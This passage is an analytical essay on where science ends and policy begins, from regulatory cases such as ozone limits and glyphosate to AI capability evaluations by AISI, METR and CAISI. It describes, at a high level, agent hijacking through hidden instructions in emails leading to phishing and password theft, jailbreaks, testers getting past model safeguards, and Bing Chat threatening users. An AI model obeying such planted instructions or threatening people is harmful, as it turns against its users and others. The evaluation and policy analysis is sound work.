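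A review of sulfites, which keep food from discolouring, went more smoothly. Some people had died of allergic reactions to sulfites. A panel working for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first suggested warning labels. After hearing from consumer groups, food companies and scientists at a public meeting, it concluded that labels would not protect everyone and recommended banning some uses, such as on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and the ban met no serious opposition.

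These cases make it plausible that early discussion helps, but there are too few of them to prove it. Sulfites were also an easier problem than Alar, because doctors had seen patients react to sulfites, whereas nobody could identify a person whose cancer came from Alar. Success here is also measured by whether people accepted the result, and people can accept a committee's conclusion even when it is wrong.

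Jasanoff still wants scientists and policymakers to have separate roles. She thinks advice carries weight partly because it comes from a body that looks insulated from politics. But she rejects the idea that such a body can confine itself to pure fact. The Red Book took nearly the opposite view. It separated the scientific and policy tasks in concept but did not call for separate organisations to do them.

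### The science charade

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner studied the same ozone limit in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) and was much harsher about it. She accused agencies of a "science charade", in which they exaggerate what science contributed to a standard to avoid accountability for its policy choices.

The scientific evidence in the late 1970s could justify any limit from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. White House staff wanted a looser limit for the sake of the economy, while health advocates inside the EPA wanted to keep the existing 0.08. Douglas Costle, the EPA's administrator, chose 0.12. He later said that any number would have been a political loser, and that the choice "was a value judgment". But in its official explanation in 1979, the EPA presented fifteen pages of medical evidence, conceded near the end that no set of facts could select an undisputed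 number, and credited the choice to the administrator's "informed scientific judgment". The EPA thus presented the result to the public as science, although it had called part of the decision policy when it wanted to keep its advisers out.

Not every charade is deliberate. Wagner thinks that many officials sincerely mistake a policy choice, such as which model to use for low doses, for a technical one. But she also finds political, legal and institutional incentives that make exaggeration a rational way for an agency to behave:

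- Officials can blame an unpopular limit on the science.
- Many statutes tell agencies to set limits at whatever level protects health. An agency that admits science cannot identify that level seems to admit that it has not done what the law requires.
- Judges are reluctant to second-guess scientists. In 1983 the Supreme Court told lower courts to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, so a choice that looks scientific is more likely to survive a lawsuit.
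- Technical documents discourage the public from taking part, which means fewer objections to answer.

The Clean Air Act also bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets these limits, so an administrator who has considered costs anyway has a strong reason not to say so.

Courts sometimes demand more. In 1999 a federal appeals court sent Browner's limits back to the EPA because the agency had not explained why it chose those levels. The judges compared the agency to someone who is told to pick "big guys" and says that height and weight will count, but not how tall or heavy a person must be. Oren reads the decision mainly as a demand for a better explanation. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2001, so the EPA never had to name a general cut-off.

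Wagner argues that the charade also slows regulation, because opponents can keep disputing incomplete science instead of debating the policy. By 1987, agencies had issued fewer than 15% of the standards they needed under laws that based limits on science. They issued about three times as many in the same time where limits depended on what technology could achieve. This comparison measures only speed, not how well the standards protected people. She proposes that agencies be required to state which parts of a decision are science and which are policy, and that courts check whether the statement is accurate.

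### Whether more research settles disputes

Wagner's remedy assumes that experts can agree on what the science says. Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, doubted this in his 2004 article "How science makes environmental controversies worse". Nature is complicated, and each discipline studies a different part of it with its own methods. A geneticist may look at a modified crop and see a small, well-understood change to a plant, while an ecologist sees a new organism spreading through a landscape nobody fully understands. Both can do sound work. Supporters of the crop will cite the geneticist and opponents will cite the ecologist, so more research gives each side more to cite. Sarewitz called this an "excess of objectivity". He thought that politicians should argue openly about values first, and that science becomes more useful once they have agreed on a goal.

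Todt and Luján (2025), in *Methodological tensions in risk assessment and benefit assessment*, similarly conclude that no amount of science would resolve some regulatory disputes. One of their examples concerns food labels that promise a health benefit. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, wants to stop consumers from paying for benefits that do not exist, so it usually expects randomised trials. Its critics want more people to eat healthy food and would accept weaker evidence, because a demand for trials also keeps true claims off labels. Although another trial may show whether a particular food works, it can't show whether allowing a false claim is worse than blocking a true one.

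New research can sometimes settle a dispute between committed political opponents. Congress kept saccharin on sale despite studies linking it to bladder tumours in rats, and its determined supporters and opponents disagreed over whether those results applied to humans. Later research showed that saccharin causes the tumours through a process that does not occur in people, and in 2000 the US government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens.

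### Three verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, is a harder case. Three public bodies published conclusions about it within eighteen months, including the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization.

| | IARC, March 2015 | EFSA, November 2015 | EPA, September 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Probably causes cancer in humans | Unlikely to pose a cancer hazard | Not likely to cause cancer at doses relevant to its risk assessment |
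| Question | Can it cause cancer at all? | Can it cause cancer at all, and how much is safe to eat? | Does it cause cancer at realistic doses? |
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products that contain it | Mainly glyphosate alone | Mainly glyphosate alone |
| Evidence | Public studies only | Public studies and unpublished company studies | Public studies and unpublished company studies |

The common explanation for the disagreement, that IARC assesses hazard (whether something can cause cancer) and regulators assess risk (how likely it is to do so in practice), works fairly well for the EPA but not for EFSA. The EPA's conclusion covered only certain doses, and a chemical could cause cancer in heavily exposed farm workers and still be harmless in the amounts found on bread. EFSA's conclusion, like IARC's, was about hazard. EU law bars most pesticides that are known or presumed carcinogens,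 largely regardless of the dose, so EFSA had to answer much the same question as IARC. The main difference between their questions was that IARC also considered commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals that may be more toxic.

IARC and the EPA also used different evidence. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the tests for genetic damage that each had listed. The EPA had relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which found no damage. IARC had relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70% of which did find damage. Benbrook had worked as an expert witness for people suing the manufacturer, but readers can check his counts against the two bodies' own tables. The gap might exist because the company studies were biased, journals preferred positive results, or more of the published studies tested commercial products.

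Even when the three bodies had the same data, they weighed them differently. In a 1983 experiment, male mice ate glyphosate for two years. Kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 undosed mice, 0 of 49 on the low dose, 1 of 50 on the middle dose and 3 of 50 on the high dose. A trend this strong across all four groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but a difference this large between the high-dose and undosed mice would arise by chance about 32% of the time.

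IARC treated the trend as evidence of cancer. EFSA gave trends like this little weight because the direct comparisons were not significant, the extra tumours appeared only at very high doses, and undosed mice in other experiments had similar rates. The single tumour among the undosed mice was also disputed. A pathologist hired by the manufacturer, Monsanto, found it on a second reading of the slides. Without that tumour, chance would produce such a trend less than 1% of the time.

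Only some of these differences support Sarewitz. Regulators could remove much of the first two by assessing the products people actually spray and by publishing the company studies. The third is partly technical, since statisticians can say which test is better at detecting a real effect of dose. Researchers given identical data also often disagree when nothing political is at stake. But part of the third difference is a judgment about how much evidence should count as a warning. Later research has not settled that, and it has given each side a respectable study to cite, as Sarewitz would have predicted. In 2018 a study of about 54,000 American pesticide users found no overall link between glyphosate and cancer. In 2019 a review that combined the most heavily exposed people from that study and five others found a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

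### Organisations that answer to both sides

If neither scientists nor politicians can draw the line alone, an organisation between them might help. The political scientist David Guston called such bodies "boundary organisations". They bring in people from both sides, along with staff who mediate. They answer separately to each side, so scientists can object if the work is poor and politicians can object if it is useless.

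The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry set up in 1980 to study exhaust fumes, fits the description. Jasanoff explains that the two adversaries shared the cost, and that panels of scientists kept the research from becoming identified with either. The institute proved useful in the fight over Browner's limit on fine particles. The EPA had relied heavily on a Harvard study that followed about 8,000 adults in six cities and found more deaths where the air was dirtier. Industry wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard gave the data to the institute, whose analysts largely confirmed the findings in 2000 without saying what the limit should be.

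The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, has a similar design. About 30 governments helped shape it by nominating advisers to comment on drafts, but the authors, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, kept control of the text. The report describes risks and ways to reduce them without recommending policies, though the authors still have to decide which risks deserve a chapter.

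### Post-normal science and AI

In 1993 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz used the term "post-normal science" for situations in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high, and decisions urgent". Nobody can promise to find the truth in time under those conditions, so they proposed that scientists aim for quality instead, by managing uncertainty openly. They also argued that an "extended peer community" of scientists and anyone else with a stake in the issue, such as farmers, patients or local residents, should review the work.

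Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, argues that AI meets all four conditions and that the EU's AI Act is poorly suited to them. The Act recognises that AI systems change unpredictably, yet it sorts them into risk categories and relies on technical standards, as if their risks were already knowable. Industry has great influence over the committees that write those standards. Amodio fears that company priorities will come to look like objective technical requirements, which would be Wagner's charade carried out by a standards committee instead of an agency. She prefers the model of UNESCO's assessments, which are open to wider participation and examine an AI system together with the society that uses it.

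Wider review probably helps most where outsiders know something that specialists do not. Nurses can tell a standards committee how staff actually use a diagnostic tool on night shifts, but they have less to add on whether a model completed a simulated cyberattack. Consulting more people also takes time. A citizens' panel could not have reviewed the assessment of Kimi K3 in the week that CAISI and AISI had for it, but it could have helped decide months earlier which dangers to test for.

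Another risk is that experts may draw the line in a way that protects their own position. In Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, George Combe promoted phrenology, which claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. When anatomists rejected it, he told his audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves. The anatomists replied that only trained people could evaluate claims about the brain. They were right about phrenology, but Gieryn shows that they also had professional reasons for their reply, since phrenology threatened their authority and their place in the university.

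### Why a negotiated line can still be broken

As in the anatomists' case, a historian can show why people drew a line and who benefited without showing that the line was in the wrong place. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn looked at phrenology, cold fusion and other disputed cases, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else. That is good evidence that the boundary is not simply there to be discovered, but it does not show that every boundary is as good as any other. Some of the scholars who study boundaries clearly think some are better than others. Jasanoff, for example, prefers the second ozone review to the first, and Wagner can accuse Costle of passing off a policy choice as science only if there is some fact about where the science ran out.

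On her account, the evidence could not settle which number to choose between 0.08 and 0.25 parts per million. Costle needed a value judgment to choose 0.12 from that range, but no value judgment could have justified claiming that the evidence showed 0.5 to be harmless. Scientists may argue about the ends of the range and have to negotiate them. But once they publish the range, outsiders can tell whether an official has chosen a number inside it or changed it to fit the number.

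An agency can also break a line between science and policy that is known to be a compromise. The EPA's guidelines for assessing carcinogens grew out of decades of argument between agency scientists, outside advisers, industry and the White House. In June 2022 a federal appeals court used them to reject the agency's conclusion that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer. The EPA had said that it could not determine whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and its guidelines did not allow it to conclude "not likely" from that. The judges compared what the agency had done with its published rules, so they did not have to decide where science ends and policy begins.

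## Where value choices enter an AI safety test

AI testers have few published guidelines like the EPA's and make most of their choices case by case. A dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, has six steps. Testers choose a harm, build tasks that represent it, try to bring out the model's full ability (elicitation), and pick a statistic to summarise the results. They or others then compare the result with a threshold and decide how to word the conclusion.

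A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows most of these steps. AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on an attacker's machine with no login details for the company's systems. It had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's administrator. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

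### Choosing the harm and building the tasks

A cyber test measures only hacking ability, so it cannot reveal other dangers. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on much the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. The researchers' own list added discrimination and economic disruption, among others. They warned that a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced capabilities could distract from harms that existing systems already cause. If nobody tests hiring software for bias, the harm falls on the applicants it wrongly rejects.

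Convenience also influences which harms testers choose to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that testers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. The same model may still describe that group in subtly different language, which is much harder to measure. A list of harms that are easy to measure may therefore leave out some of the worst ones.

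Testers then have to decide how closely the tasks should resemble the real thing. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, compare three ways of testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

- HonestCyberEval directs the model to the pieces of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap to run. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success says little about real attacks.
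- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and testers have to set up several systems to run it.
- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws, and appears to be the most expensive.

EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, so the AI Office cannot always demand the most thorough test. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Office, suggest starting with a cheap test and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They accept that choosing the right balance takes a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Stopping too early may result in people being harmed in an attack, while demanding too much testing imposes unnecessary costs on developers, which are hardest for small developers to bear.

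### Elicitation

A test measures what a model did under conditions the testers set, including its tools, instructions and token limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. AISI had based some of its earlier cyber estimates on a limit of 2.5 million, which would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens per task (on a weighted count) in one of its 2026 cyber tests. It also noted that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, tend to be lower than other testers'. The likely reasons were differences in instructions, tools and token limits, so two testers can report different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

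AISI also tested the OpenAI models without the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. The results show what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, but overstate what an ordinary customer could do. It is reasonable to assume that skilled attackers could get round them. By December 2025, AISI had found some way past the protections of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

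Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, which harms the people it is later used against. Strong elicitation may lead a developer to restrict a model that few people could have misused, depriving customers who wanted it for legitimate work, including network defenders.

### Choosing the statistic

Suppose that a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at a cyberattack, that the attempts are independent, and that a rule restricts any model that scores 50% or more. The verdict depends on what the tester counts as the score:

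| Statistic | Calculation | Score | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 0.1 | 10% | No |
| At least one success in five attempts | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% | No |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 65% | Yes |

The model is equally capable in all three rows. The third statistic is relevant for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, because one success is enough. The first is relevant for an attacker whose first failure would alert the defenders. The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. If the model always defeats one network in ten and never the others, trying again doesn't help, and the model scores 10% on all three statistics.

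Testers also have to decide how many attempts to make. A model that fails all 30 attempts scores zero but may still succeed some of the time. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so at 95% confidence the testers can rule out only rates above about 9.5%. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To rule out rates above 1%, the testers would need 299 failures in a row. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 299 attempts at that price would cost about $50,000. High scores are uncertain for the same reason, since 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%.

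METR, a non-profit evaluator, combines results from many tasks into a "time horizon". METR records how long skilled people take on each task, then estimates the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

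Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter time horizon. Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, and that they are 1 to 1 at 27 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the model reaches it only on tasks a quarter as long, or 6.75 hours. It reaches 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes, and 20% on tasks of 108 hours. The 99% figure is the relevant one for a bank that wants a model to process payments, and the 20% figure for a criminal who can tolerate four failures for every success.

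AISI has estimated time horizons for cyber tasks at both 50% and 80% success. In November 2025 it found that both were doubling every eight months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. By February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months for 80% success, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The choice between 50% and 80% made no difference to the November growth rate, but it could decide whether a particular model crosses a fixed threshold. Nathan Witkin raised a more basic objection in January 2026 in Transformer, a newsletter about AI, arguing that the design of METR's benchmark was not good enough for the influence it had gained.

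Journalists also choose which statistic to report. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest of 12 runs at solving Zero Energy took five hours, and the median was 15.4 hours. Engadget put the five-hour figure in its headline, and The Jakarta Post gave no other time for the model. Defenders can use the fastest run to judge how little time they might have, but the median is a better guide to how long the model usually takes.

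### Setting the threshold

Whoever sets a threshold decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger (the error-cost rule). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds too. Raman and colleagues describe three kinds of threshold. A threshold for computing power is a common first filter, but computing power is only one of the things that make a model dangerous. A threshold for capability is more closely tied to danger, though a capable model with good safeguards may do little harm. A threshold for risk is based on what people care about, which is how likely and how severe the harm is, but estimates for rare catastrophes are so uncertain that they may give only a very broad range.

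Companies have mostly chosen capability. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber covers models that could help with complex intrusions or with developing zero-day exploits. In December 2025 the company warned that its next models might reach that level, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports. Its models' success rate on hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. But "High" describes what a model could help someone do, so OpenAI still has to judge which test scores meet the description.

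The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives outsiders more of a role. The final version of July 2025 requires rigorous evaluations of specific risks, with more extensive testing if lighter tests raise concerns. But it lets each developer propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can then question. In the United States, the threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified, so the public cannot debate it.

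In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable. They base their case on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave the public's representatives to decide which ones to accept. He regarded experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society. He did suggest an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, but he based it on the risks people already accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have instead used talk of an arms race with China, and of speculative threats to human existence, to justify looser standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet.

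They are right that a company has no mandate to accept risks on behalf of strangers, but their alternative is harder to apply to misuse. Starr's limit is set in deaths per year, and nobody can reliably convert 12 successes against a simulated network into that. The paper is mainly about military systems, where the danger is often that the system itself will fail. Engineers can estimate failure rates for a system with a defined job, and established safety standards fit that case much better.

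In November 2026 Anthropic decided it had reached one of its own thresholds, for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. Under its policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up counts. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, dated 10 November, Anthropic said it was relying on the overall pace of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR had published five days earlier, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster.

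A threshold that a forecast can trigger reduces the chance of acting too late, but if the forecast is wrong, the company has taken precautions sooner than it needed to. Outsiders also cannot check a forecast the way they can check a score, especially when much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously here, but another company with the same rule could say that it expected no speed-up and carry on. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection therefore applies to both cautious and reckless decisions.

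### Wording the conclusion

AISI wrote that its Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' capabilities, The Jakarta Post reported. Better tools, more tokens or a human guiding the model might have improved the results. The models had also devised attack techniques that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

By contrast, other caveats in AISI's report suggest that the test may have been easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no people watching for an attack. AISI had switched off one set of Windows security features because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router let the models impersonate machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most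 companies' networks.

"A floor" therefore fairly describes the models' skill, but not the danger to a real company, because the same models might succeed far less often against a well-defended network. AISI had some reason to stress that it might be underestimating the models, since it had just wrongly predicted that none would succeed in 2026. But it could also have written "the model took over a small network with no human defenders in 12 of 12 attempts", which is equally accurate and less alarming.

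Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. But he warned against reading the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He advised organisations to fix known flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Companies will spend money on urgent repairs that could have waited if the NCSC has overstated the danger, and some will lose their data if it has understated it.

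### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released on 30 September 2025, was politically sensitive at all six steps. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told the centre to evaluate Chinese models and to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence", so it had already largely chosen which harms to test for. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

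| Finding | A choice that shaped it |
|---|---|
| The best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best | These were the areas with the widest gap |
| A US model cost 35% less for similar performance | CAISI paired V3.1 with the small GPT-5-mini |
| DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey a hijacker | The comparison was with US frontier models, and the headline gave only a ratio |
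| The same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Testers used one common jailbreaking technique |
| DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives | CAISI looked for only one government's narratives |

The two security tests concern different victims. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent acts against its user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and words a request to get past the model's safeguards, and other people suffer the harm.

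Ratios such as "12 times" leave out the underlying rates. Twelve times could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%, and a business might reasonably accept the second risk but not the first. Some rates are available for the CCP narratives, which CAISI tested with 190 questions, according to the security news site iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, V3.1 repeated misleading narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. An English-speaking user would therefore have seen these narratives about twice as often as with an American model, but in only one answer in twenty.

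The announcement also quoted Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates", that DeepSeek was far behind, and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's findings support the claim that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones, but not his conclusion about foreign AI, because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company. Calling that reliance "dangerous" also requires a judgment about how much risk to accept, which benchmark results cannot settle. CAISI itself concluded that the shortcomings of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

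Lutnick's wording nevertheless affected how people read the findings. He had called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself. In Congress, Representative Darin LaHood cited the evaluation to support banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

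Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a "political hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argues that the evaluation confuses two kinds of user. People who use DeepSeek's app send their data to servers in China, while people who download the model and run it themselves send nothing. He also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce, did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, and never tested American models for American bias.

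He is wrong about the open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Running a model locally does not prevent hijacking either, since an agent on a company's own server can still follow instructions in a malicious email and send passwords to a stranger. Supporters of the testing stress this practical use. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (June 2026) describes helping researchers and businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

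The complaint about private benchmarks is stronger. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI testing, argues that benchmarks should meet the same standards of transparency as the models they measure. But if testers publish their questions, developers can train models on the answers. A tester can reduce this conflict by letting an independent body inspect the private questions, or by publishing them once they are no longer in use.

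A later study partly answers the complaint about American bias. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and 100 on sensitive American ones to DeepSeek-R1 and several other models. R1's answers differed significantly from the others' on China but not on the United States. However, most of the other models were Western, and this kind of comparison cannot detect a bias that all the models share. An Amazon-hosted version of R1 did not differ from the other models on China, so a finding about "DeepSeek" may depend on which version the testers used.

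None of this shows that anyone altered CAISI's findings. Politics openly influenced the choice of whom to test and for what, and led to a statement that went beyond what the tests could show. CAISI's later evaluations suggest that it could still publish results less flattering to American companies. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new model, was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

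CAISI also said that it had chosen its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick tests that favoured American models. It found that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tasks. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. On CAISI's cyber benchmark, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics and cyber. A tester who cared mainly about mathematics would have found a much smaller lag.

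CAISI's other reports on Chinese models were similarly mixed. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned readers not to compare these scores with those in its first DeepSeek report, because it had since expanded the set of questions. In July 2026, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese models that anyone can download. For hijacking, CAISI scored the model on the most successful of 31 attacks. This is a suitable measure if attackers can find the best method, but it makes any model look worse than an average over all 31 would.

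### How much evidence should come before regulation

If tests contain this many choices, lawmakers may want to wait for firmer evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the probability that very advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, because there are no past cases to check them against. If lawmakers acted on such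 estimates, they could justify almost any restriction, and people would lose the benefits of whatever was restricted.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights and broke apart on its tenth. By the method used above for 30 failed attacks, nine safe flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

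Their main argument depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Process rules can make companies produce the evidence that lawmakers lack, so it makes little sense to demand that evidence before passing such rules.

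Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and say that five members of Bommasani's group had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Such ties should be disclosed to readers, but they don't make the argument wrong. People with a commercial interest in saccharin also called the evidence against it weak, and later research proved them right about the risk to humans.

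The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani's group also called for model evaluations and incident reporting, though without giving regulators a specific role. A reporting rule does much less harm than a ban if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so weaker evidence can justify it. Both sides could accept that principle and still disagree about how much evidence would justify stopping a model's release.

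Since 2024, it has become much harder to argue that the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks is hypothetical. The Jakarta Post reports that such attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These attacks don't show whether models could help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. Lawmakers who want to prevent a biological attack can't wait to observe one, so much of their evidence has to come from tests.

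## How political pressure changes technical findings

An official who dislikes a test result can tell the testers to change it, but many people would usually notice. In the documented cases, officials more often influenced the choice of questions, staff, budgets or assumptions before the testing, or how a report presented the findings afterward. Some of these actions were lawful and even reasonable, so it can be hard to tell political pressure from ordinary government.

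### Choosing the questions

In 2025 the heads of several US agencies, including the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, told scientists to halt much of their research on climate change, according to Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts*. An elected government may set research priorities, and nobody had to falsify anything, but the order will affect later findings. A scientist who asks in five years how heat affects farm workers' health will find fewer studies, and may truthfully report that the evidence is limited. The damage is very hard to prove because nobody can show what a cancelled study would have found.

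### Dismissing the official in charge

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US employment figures, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him look bad. He gave no evidence (Axios, *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report*, 2025).

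The bureau surveys about 121,000 employers every month. Some of them answer late, so the bureau revises its first estimate over the following two months. A large revision may simply mean that the late answers differed from the early ones. Stephen Miran, a White House economist, told Axios that the bureau needed "fresh eyes" to deal with the revisions, but he did not repeat the claim of rigging and said he had no competing survey that contradicted the figures.

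McEntarfer could hardly have rigged the numbers alone. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, explained in Public Radio East's *A former Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner on the firing of BLS head* (2025) that the commissioner sees the figures only once they are final and has no access to the data or systems behind them. She added that a commissioner who tried to interfere would soon face resignations and whistleblowers.

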